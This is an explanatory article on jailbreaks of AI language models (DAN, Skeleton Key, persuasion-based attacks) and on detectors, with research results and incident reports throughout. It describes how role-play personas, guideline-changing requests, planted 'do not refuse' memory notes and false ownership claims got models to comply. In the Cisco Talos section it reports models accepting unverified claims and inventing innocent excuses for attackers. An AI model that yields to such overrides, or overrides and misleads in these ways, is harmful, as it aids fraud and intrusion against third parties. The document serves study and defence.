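# Jailbreaks of AI Language Models (DAN, Skeleton Key, Many-Shot and Crescendo) and How They Are Detected

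## What a jailbreak is and what a detector has to decide

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI language model to produce something its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. It can be a paragraph of role-play pasted into a chat window or a long conversation run by another program. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media almost as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022. Developers have responded with more training and with detectors, which are components that flag a suspected jailbreak or the harmful output it produces.

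### How a model learns to refuse

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a chat, the text begins with the operator's instructions (the system message), followed by the user's message, and the model fills in the turn marked as the assistant's. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* that the user is in effect talking to a character in a story the model is writing, and that later training brings out and refines this character.

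Safety training is part of that refinement. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward it for answers that human or automated raters prefer. The resulting change can be surprisingly narrow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, that had no safety training. It produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The model already tended to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the apology likely.

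Consistent with this, the trained models' predictions differed from the raw models' mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because people who write training examples rarely start to help with a crime and then stop, and because a model that always opens with a refusal gives the reward process nothing to correct later in the answer.

So the model still has the knowledge. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, call this the gap between what a model "can" do and what it "will" do, and better models have not closed it. A jailbroken model can also stay capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest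 thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more reliably, either. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported, in *Security Stress Test* (2026), that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of tests, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

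Most later research builds on the definition in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). An attacker takes a prompt P that the model would refuse and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The answer has to be on topic because a model that misreads P′ and answers a different question hasn't refused, but hasn't helped the attacker either. Wei and colleagues classify such cases as "unclear". They did not grade answers for accuracy, so their success rates measure how often refusal failed and are weak evidence of how much help the attacker received.

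People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) coined and has tried to keep separate. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by whether an application joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, which the model may then treat as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text reaches the model through a document or web page. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a page, and a line hidden in the page tells the assistant to forward the user's email. The user is the victim of that attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and the target is the model's own refusals.

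Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since a planted document can contain a jailbreak. Writers also use the terms differently. According to Real Python, the security organisation OWASP classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A product sold as a prompt-injection detector may therefore cover both, or only one.

### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a developer uses examples in plain English to train a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels.

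A user asks who the murderer is and adds that the reply must open with a cheerful yes. Models learn to follow harmless instructions like the one about the opening, but after a cheerful yes, the most likely continuation is the murderer's name. The training to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly conflicts with the training to refuse, a problem called competing objectives.

Another user sends the same question in Morse code. The model learned Morse code from web text, but its safety training included none, so it answers instead of refusing. This is called mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover.

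To test the first idea, the researchers tried 32 harmful prompts on GPT-4. Asking the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement worked on 22% of them, but asking it to begin with "Hello!" worked on only 6%. Instructions not to use the usual refusal phrases worked on 25%, and the reverse instructions worked on none. The first comparison is suggestive at best, because it is based on seven successes against two.

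For the second idea, they used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With both the request and the answer in Base64, GPT-4 complied on 34% of the prompts. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied on 3% and gave "unclear" answers on 91%, mostly because it could not decode the text. When tricks of both kinds were combined, GPT-4 complied on 94%. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of these commercial models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

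The two causes are still a standard way to sort attacks, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses them. Later work has changed what each cause means.

If refusal depends mostly on the opening tokens of an answer, competing objectives conflict mainly there, and an attacker only needs to get past them. When Qi and colleagues started the answers of safety-trained models with a few tokens of harmful text, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this shallowness as an established fact about current models. Training against it is difficult, and *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that involves both causes. After a model was tuned to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt, most of the other kinds became more effective as attacks.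 The refusal training had not generalized to them, and refusing abruptly also conflicted with the model's basic training to continue a text coherently.

Rare languages are the best-studied case of mismatched generalisation. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), translating harmful prompts into languages with little online text once succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for major languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three small open models and traced the problem largely to the step between detecting harm and refusing, rather than to a failure to detect harm. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in major languages but only 43.9% in rare ones. The researchers took the models' average internal state on harmful prompts in major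 languages and subtracted the average on harmless ones. This gives a direction in the space of internal states, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. In most of the languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But scores were lower overall in the rare languages, often too low to trigger a refusal. Adding more of the direction to the models' internal states restored many refusals.

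The language gap has mostly closed in frontier models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran an older multilingual test on 13 models and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in rare languages and 22.2% in major ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was under half a percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1-8B. Results also depend on whether a test measures unsafe answers or refusals. Gemma-2-9B has a gap of only 0.7 points in unsafe answers in this test, yet Aziz and colleagues saw its refusals drop by 24 points. A model that doesn't refuse a prompt in Khmer may still not write anything dangerous. The two teams also used different prompts and mostly different languages.

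Encodings, by contrast, have become more useful to attackers as models improve, because more capable models can read more of them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that plain Base64 had limited effect on the open models that could read it, and that one model could not read it at all. But Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer frontier models can learn an unfamiliar cipher from the prompt alone, and that their safety training weakens or fails when they use it. Developers can add a language such as Swahili to the safety training, but not every cipher that someone might invent.

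### The four families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same model behaviour, whatever their wording. Four families have become standard reference points. In DAN ("Do Anything Now") and similar jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. In Skeleton Key, which Microsoft disclosed in 2024, the user asks the model to change its rules so that it answers harmful requests with a warning instead of refusing them. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model follows the pattern. Crescendo begins with a harmless question and escalates over several turns, each building on the model's last reply.

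### Where a detector can sit

Not every defence is a detector. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six stages of defence, and some of them, such as extra training or rewriting the user's prompt, change the model or the prompt without flagging anything. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, groups the components that do flag things by whether they act before, during or after the model's work.

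A detector placed before the model receives the prompt and perhaps the earlier conversation. It can stop an attack before the model runs, but it has to predict how the model would respond, and it can judge only what it can decode. A small filter in front of a very capable model may not be able to read Base64, for example, and would then pass a Base64 request to a model that can. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as capable as the model they protect.

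During generation, a detector can use the model's internal state. It usually does this with an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input rather than the text. The rare-language results give some reason to expect a usable signal there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another. It found that, at the right tokens, the internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. A company that rents a model over the internet normally cannot inspect its internals, so the model's developer has to build the probe.

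A detector placed after the model can examine the answer itself, which is what the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues call this the last line of defence and note that it may add delay, since it has to wait for the response. An encoded answer can get past it, just as an encoded request can get past a filter placed before the model.

The survey's widest unit of analysis is the whole conversation, but a provider that keeps records can also look across an account's history. Wei and colleagues tried 28 methods on 32 prompts, and for every prompt at least one method worked against GPT-4 and at least one against Claude v1.3. An attacker working through such a list would get many refusals before each success. One refusal means little, but thirty from the same account in an afternoon are hard to explain innocently. However, this kind of detection comes late, and an attacker with several accounts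 can spread the attempts across them.

### What the detector is asked

Detectors also differ in the question they answer, and the answers can disagree about the same exchange.

| Exchange | Looks like a known trick? | Harmful request? | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role-play prompt wrapped around a request for a cake recipe | Yes | No | No |
| A plain request for help with a crime, which the model refuses | No | Yes | No |
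| The last step of a gradual escalation, which the model answers | No | Not when read alone | Yes |
| A harmful request in a newly invented cipher, answered in the same cipher | Perhaps | Yes, but only to a detector that can decode it | Yes, with the same condition |

Some tools detect only tricks. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It catches the garbled strings that automated attacks append to a request, and Wang and colleagues describe it as limited to those. Other tools try to identify what the user wants. SelfDefend, for instance, has a language model summarise the intention behind a prompt before judging it. Llama Guard, a guard model (a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe), assesses the answer together with the prompt. WildGuard judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful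 and whether the model refused.

Every detector has a detection rate, the share of real jailbreaks it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both depend on what the tester wants the detector to decide. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and a human or automated judge finds the answer harmful. By that standard, a filter does no harm when it misses a prompt that the model then refuses. A filter that blocks the role-play request for a cake recipe has correctly detected the trick but turned away a harmless user.

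## DAN and role-play prompts: evidence from forums and attackers' logs

### How DAN arose and changed

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker posted a prompt on Reddit. It told the chatbot to play DAN, an AI free of the usual rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the post rose to the top of a forum for ChatGPT users, who began copying and extending it. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide, dated 15 December, to a different user.

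The early authors were mostly hobbyists. Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) that Walker spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. Other users were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, but Walker wanted a neutral one, partly because he thought the restrictions also blocked harmless content. The user who wrote a later version called it a fun task and wanted to see how popular the post would get. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, describes DAN alongside similar tricks, such as telling the model that a forbidden text was for a film scene.

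Within days, some users found that Walker's prompt had stopped working. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February, added a game in which the character started with 35 points, lost four for each refusal, and would "cease to exist" at zero. DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM followed three days later. When a Vice reporter tried the role-play that week for the article *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, ChatGPT took on the role but refused the worst requests "even as DAN".

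OpenAI declined to comment to either outlet. Its chief technology officer had said the company was updating the model weekly, but the claim that OpenAI blocked particular versions of DAN comes from users whose prompts failed.

### What each part of the prompt does

Marks and colleagues argue that a chatbot's user is in effect talking to a character. If so, DAN is an attempt to replace that character with another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this idea some support, finding that the default assistant character corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state and that deliberate prompting can push the model away from that character. Safety training mostly teaches the model how the assistant character behaves, so it may have less effect when the model is playing a different one.

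The order to stay in character is meant for cases where the model drops the DAN persona and refuses a request. A short reminder could then restore the persona, because models tend to follow instructions and to keep a text consistent with what came before.

DAN 5.0's author described the penalty as a way of scaring the model. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist interviewed by The Washington Post, gave a simpler explanation, that the model produces likely text and a character threatened with death in a story will probably give in. This is an expert's interpretation of what users posted, and nobody had compared the prompt with and without the threat under controlled conditions.

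Many later versions asked for two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the character. The usual refusal can then go in the first answer, while the second starts with the character's name instead of an apology. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on an answer's first tokens. Other versions banned common refusal phrases or told the model to invent whatever it did not know. In all of them, the instruction to play a part competes with the training to refuse.

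### What a year of forum posts contains

The main study of these prompts is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its final version, published at the security conference ACM CCS in 2024, covers December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users or websites had labelled them that way. Three people then checked 400 of the prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

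Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for over 100 days, and the most active one refined and shared 36 prompts across three Discord servers in about eight months. Most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023. From September, more than three quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish prompts for others to run.

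To find variants of the same prompt, the researchers counted the character edits separating each pair of prompts, linked the similar ones and ran a clustering algorithm on the links. This produced 131 groups of similar prompts, which they called "communities". About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources.

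The researchers group DAN and its close variants into a community of prompts called "Basic", which was active from 8 January to 11 October 2023. The researchers suggest that it died out because vendors kept patching against it. Prompts in the "Advanced" community were more than twice as long, at 934 tokens against 426, and combined the role-play with a claim that the model was in developer mode. Across the collection, jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over the year. The extra length may not have helped, since the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and could be due to chance.

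In a comparison of meaning, most of these jailbreaks were similar to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories, which also ask the model to play a character. A detector may therefore struggle to separate them from harmless role-play.

### How well the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues picked five prompts from each of the 11 larger communities: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, then asked every question five times with every prompt. This gave 107,250 samples (13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5), which they ran on six models. The attack success rates below are shares of attempts.

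| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. In a random sample of 129 less popular prompts from the smaller communities, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 64.4%, and 16 of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

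The averages are hard to interpret, though, because the 13 scenarios include political lobbying and legal, financial and medical advice, which the models often helped with anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one, because some of the prompts caused it to refuse. Jailbreaks had a much clearer effect on requests that the model normally refused. The success rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud and from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity.

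These figures are also weak evidence of how useful the answers were. The researchers used ChatGLM, one of the six models under test, to judge whether each response answered the question. Its judgments matched their own labels on 89.8% of a sample of 400. But many of the prompts include instructions to make up missing information, and an invented answer could still count as a success.

The tone of the answers depended on the persona. One community's prompts explicitly demanded profanity in every sentence, and the researchers found, using an automated toxicity score, that more than 22% of the answers to them were toxic. The figure for the original DAN group was 0.01%, so a filter that looks for offensive language would have missed nearly all of its answers.

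An earlier test on ChatGPT, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), also found high success rates. They ranged by prompt pattern from 69.0%, for prompts disguised as computer programs, to 93.5%, for prompts that asked the model to simulate a jailbreak.

### The safeguards of 2023

Shen and colleagues added three external safeguards to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies the response, lowered the success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The OpenChatKit moderation model, which reads both question and response, lowered it by 3.0 points, and the jailbreak filter in Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which has a language model assess the question, lowered it by 1.9. Against the most effective prompt, OpenAI's endpoint lowered the rate by 43.1 points, while the other two lowered it by about three points or less.

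The endpoint's largest reduction, 83 points, was on health questions. That is odd for a classifier whose categories include violence, sexual content, hate and harassment. It may have reacted to the crude language that some of the prompts require rather than to the medical advice.

OpenAI's own changes had a larger effect. The 55 prompts worked about as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, but on the November version their average success rate fell to 10.3%, and 39 of them fell below 10%. The model still answered the same questions as often as before when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak prompt, but with the failed prompts attached it refused even to add one and one. This suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, whatever the question. The safeguard was fragile, since light rewording raised the success rate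 of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Rules that match DAN's wording have the same weakness.

### Old prompts on newer models

The best recent test, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), ran 70 known jailbreaks, including DAN, on 15 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, among them Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the test questions. The most effective jailbreak raised that to 73% on average. AIM, a persona prompt already circulating in March 2023, was still among the top three.

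The results varied greatly between models. On gpt-oss-20b, the prompt with the highest overall success rate worked only 6% of the time. But an algorithm that tried jailbreaks from the same set of 70 and learned which ones worked reached 49% on that model, using prompts that did poorly on others. So a model can resist the most famous prompts and still be vulnerable to obscure ones of the same age.

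There is much less evidence on closed models. In a small trial on xAI's Grok, Shukla and colleagues reused what their algorithm had learned from a Llama model and succeeded 21% of the time. The rate changed with the settings and even the time of day, and they could not distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters around it.

New personas can work where old ones have failed. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, to write persona descriptions. One persona developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on a Qwen model. The test counted refusals rather than harmful answers, but it indicates that developers had blocked particular wordings more thoroughly than the behaviour DAN exploits.

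### What forum collections miss

A forum post shows that someone thought a prompt was worth sharing, but not how many people used it, for what, or how often it failed. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which studied detection as attacks change, had to simulate users' choices from votes on a jailbreak website. It assumed that novices picked prompts in proportion to their total votes and that experienced users picked those gaining votes fastest. These are reasonable guesses, but the votes can't confirm them.

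Even Shen and colleagues' large collection has gaps. Its earliest prompt from the main ChatGPT forum dates from February 2023, so it appears to lack Walker's original post. Some users also hid their prompts. One community's prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking each other not to spread them, to avoid detection.

Skilled attackers may never post their methods. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried on Claude models came from expert testers and bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Nineteen of them used ciphers, and only a minority used role-play. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of 17 attack techniques, found that attacks which did not start from human-written prompts were harder to defend against. Forum prompts are therefore one of the easier tests for a detector.

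Logs of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *WildChat* (2024) collected a million ChatGPT conversations and lists several jailbreak prompts from them, including a long set of instructions for sexualised interactive stories. But the users were anonymous and reached the chatbot through a free page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that these users were probably more technical than average and that heavy users dominate the data. The share of jailbreaks in *WildChat* would therefore not be a good estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

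### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which examines what criminals type into AI coding tools. Researchers collected the prompt logs and instruction files that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's machine. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

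Usually the user just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many users said they owned the target. Others called the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag exercise (a contest in which people attack systems built for the purpose). One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as capture-the-flag, although the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions.

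A single claim could reverse a model's judgement. One operator was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website, and the model accepted this without evidence. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

Personas appeared in the logs, but in a new form. A fraud operator, probably Russian-speaking, saved a note in the assistant's long-term memory saying that all targets were approved and that it should not refuse. The note applied to every later session, whereas DAN's users had to keep reminding the model to stay in character. A Spanish-speaking operator gave an agent the identity of a criminal hacker. The model still objected to attacking an app, and the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did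 the work.

Unlike most forum posts, the logs also record failed attempts. Models asked for written authorisation, declined to build a page for stealing passwords and refused to run an exploit against a live website. But they were inconsistent. A Brazilian operator met some of these refusals, yet elsewhere in the same logs a short claim to own the site was enough to make the model comply. In another case, an operator who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model objected only after writing a working version.

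These claims pose a different problem for detectors than DAN prompts, which are instructions to ignore the model's rules, often in recognisable wording. A claim of ownership is a reason why the rules would allow the request, and an honest security tester would write the same sentence. Cisco Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher whose instruction file listed the permitted targets of a real bug-bounty programme. Detectors can't tell from the text alone whether such a claim is true. Experiments covered in the discussion of Skeleton Key test how much claims of authority change a model's responses.

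The logs can't show how common these tactics are. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many logs it examined or what share of requests succeeded, and its sample includes only people who left their files exposed. The cases also come mostly from hacking and online fraud, where much of the work resembles a legitimate job. Someone asking for help with a nerve agent has no equally ordinary excuse and may be more likely to need an elaborate jailbreak.

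## Skeleton Key: evidence from a vendor's disclosure

### Changing the rules

The fraud operator in the Cisco Talos logs got around refusals by adding to the assistant's standing instructions. In June 2024 Microsoft had described a jailbreak that does something similar within one conversation, and named it Skeleton Key.

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user first asks the model to add to its guidelines so that it answers every request and puts a warning before any answer it would previously have refused to give. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user also claims to be trained in safety and ethics and says the output is only for research. If this works, the model replies that it has updated its guidelines, and the user can then ask for forbidden material directly.

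Unlike DAN, Skeleton Key keeps the usual assistant character and changes only its rule for handling harmful requests. The change can even look responsible because it has the assistant add a warning, which is a kind of safety measure.

Microsoft classes the attack as "forced instruction-following" but doesn't explain further why it works. Earlier findings suggest possible reasons. Competing objectives are a likely cause, and the warning replaces the apology that usually opens a refusal. Once the model has agreed to the new rule, its agreement also becomes part of the text it continues.

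### What Microsoft tested

In April and May 2024, Microsoft tested the attack on Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The tasks covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all seven models "complied fully and without censorship", though they added the requested warning.

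Skeleton Key worked on GPT-4 only when the request was in the system message rather than a user's message. Most chat software doesn't let users write the system message, but developers can do so through OpenAI's programming interface.

Microsoft did not report how many attempts it made, how often the attack failed or how it judged the answers. It also reported no control condition in which the same requests were sent without the jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that such details can greatly change a result. In their tests on three open-weight models, attacks in rare languages had an average success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching, but 2.7% when another language model graded the answers. In a separate experiment, sending each request 100 times, unchanged, gave a success rate of 50% by the same grader's standard.

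Microsoft's "complied fully" could therefore mean that an attack succeeded once after many failures. The missing control matters most for milder categories, such as political content, because models may comply with those requests without any jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues found.

A disclosure like this can still establish that an attack exists, because that takes only one success per model. Success against models from six companies suggests that the weakness comes from something their training has in common. Others could check the claim, since Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing and added the attack to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the disclosure, since it recommends its own filters in the post, but it also disclosed that it had changed its Copilot assistants in response to the attack.

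### The instruction hierarchy

Microsoft took GPT-4's resistance as a sign that the model distinguished system messages from user text. That is plausible, although a single model's resistance could have other causes. Two months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published a way to train models to make that distinction in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that many attacks work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It ranked system messages first, then user messages, then text returned by tools, such as web pages.

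A model that ignored its users entirely would be useless, so the training needs two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and trained the model to answer as it would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For example, if the system message tells the model to translate a text, it should translate any commands in the text rather than obey them. The model should refuse when it can't simply ignore an instruction, as with a request to become DAN.

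On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The improvement was not guaranteed, because a jailbreak often conflicts with the model's safety training rather than with the system message. The training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

The first products with this training were not very robust. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger concluded that GPT-4o mini's system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. OpenAI has since added a level for developers, below its own system messages and above the user, so a developer's request to loosen the rules, like the one that worked on GPT-4, should no longer have the highest rank.

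*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN or never using a certain word, while an attacker model kept inventing messages to make it fail. A short program could check each answer, which avoided the errors of a language-model judge. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, the trained model behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original. The trained model was also better at resisting attacks in which the user's text contains a forged system message that gives the attacker authority. These attacks are a later way of presenting a request as a change of policy.

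Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success. The attackers eventually succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, but only 1.5% and 0.4% of individual attempts worked. People tried about 52 times per task against the trained model. The success rate per task depends heavily on the number of attempts, which Microsoft's report omits. The tasks involved things like PINs and forbidden words, so the figures don't directly measure how often someone could obtain dangerous information.

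OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the company's newest model resisted such overrides 99.99% of the time. The attacks came from tests built on GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models against an attacker of this kind, so the figure may be a weaker guide to how the model handles methods that GPT-Red doesn't use.

Other models vary much more. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The tests covered areas such as permitted topics, output formats and tool use.

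Simply placing text in the system message may give it little protection. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions, varying each instruction's position and label. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model usually followed the later message. In tasks about choosing tools and files, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message (or its equivalent) than when the same text came first in a labelled user message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included an instruction hierarchy, did follow the policy in most of the conflicts where they acted on either instruction.

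A model can also detect a conflict between instructions without resolving it in the operator's favour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal state predicted which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that state raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The test used only four conflicts, all about style and formatting.

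### Claimed authority and other persuasion

Laddha and colleagues also cite an experiment in which phrases such as "CEO requires", placed in a user's message, influenced models more than the system role did. Skeleton Key's claim of safety training may work in a similar way. Two papers by a group that includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini report experiments on this kind of influence, which test his seven principles of persuasion. The University of Pennsylvania publicised the experiments in July 2026 in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*.

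The first, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. To test how authority affected the insult request, the researchers told the model that someone had assured the user it would help. The model complied 32% of the time when that person knew nothing about AI, and 72% when it was Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer.

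The larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), appeared in PNAS in May. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, by asking them how to make six regulated substances. Each of the seven persuasion principles had a persuasive prompt and a similar control prompt. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

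| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |

*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these rates include partial answers, which named chemicals but left out details such as quantities. A language model graded the conversations, and two people checked a sample of 70. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This makes a change easier to detect, but it means the rates don't apply to requests that models nearly always refuse.

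The authority prompts in this study are also quite different from Skeleton Key. In the published example, the user describes a scene in which either Marie Curie or a stranger asks the question. The user claims no credentials, so the result shows that mentioning an authority can matter, but it is only indirect evidence that falsely claiming to be a safety researcher would work.

The commitment condition is closer to Skeleton Key's two-step structure, because the researchers asked about the target compound only after the model had answered an easier question about a related one. Meincke and colleagues attribute the large effect to the model staying consistent with an earlier commitment. But the control conversation had no earlier answer, so the model may also have been copying the pattern of its previous reply or using the chemistry in it.

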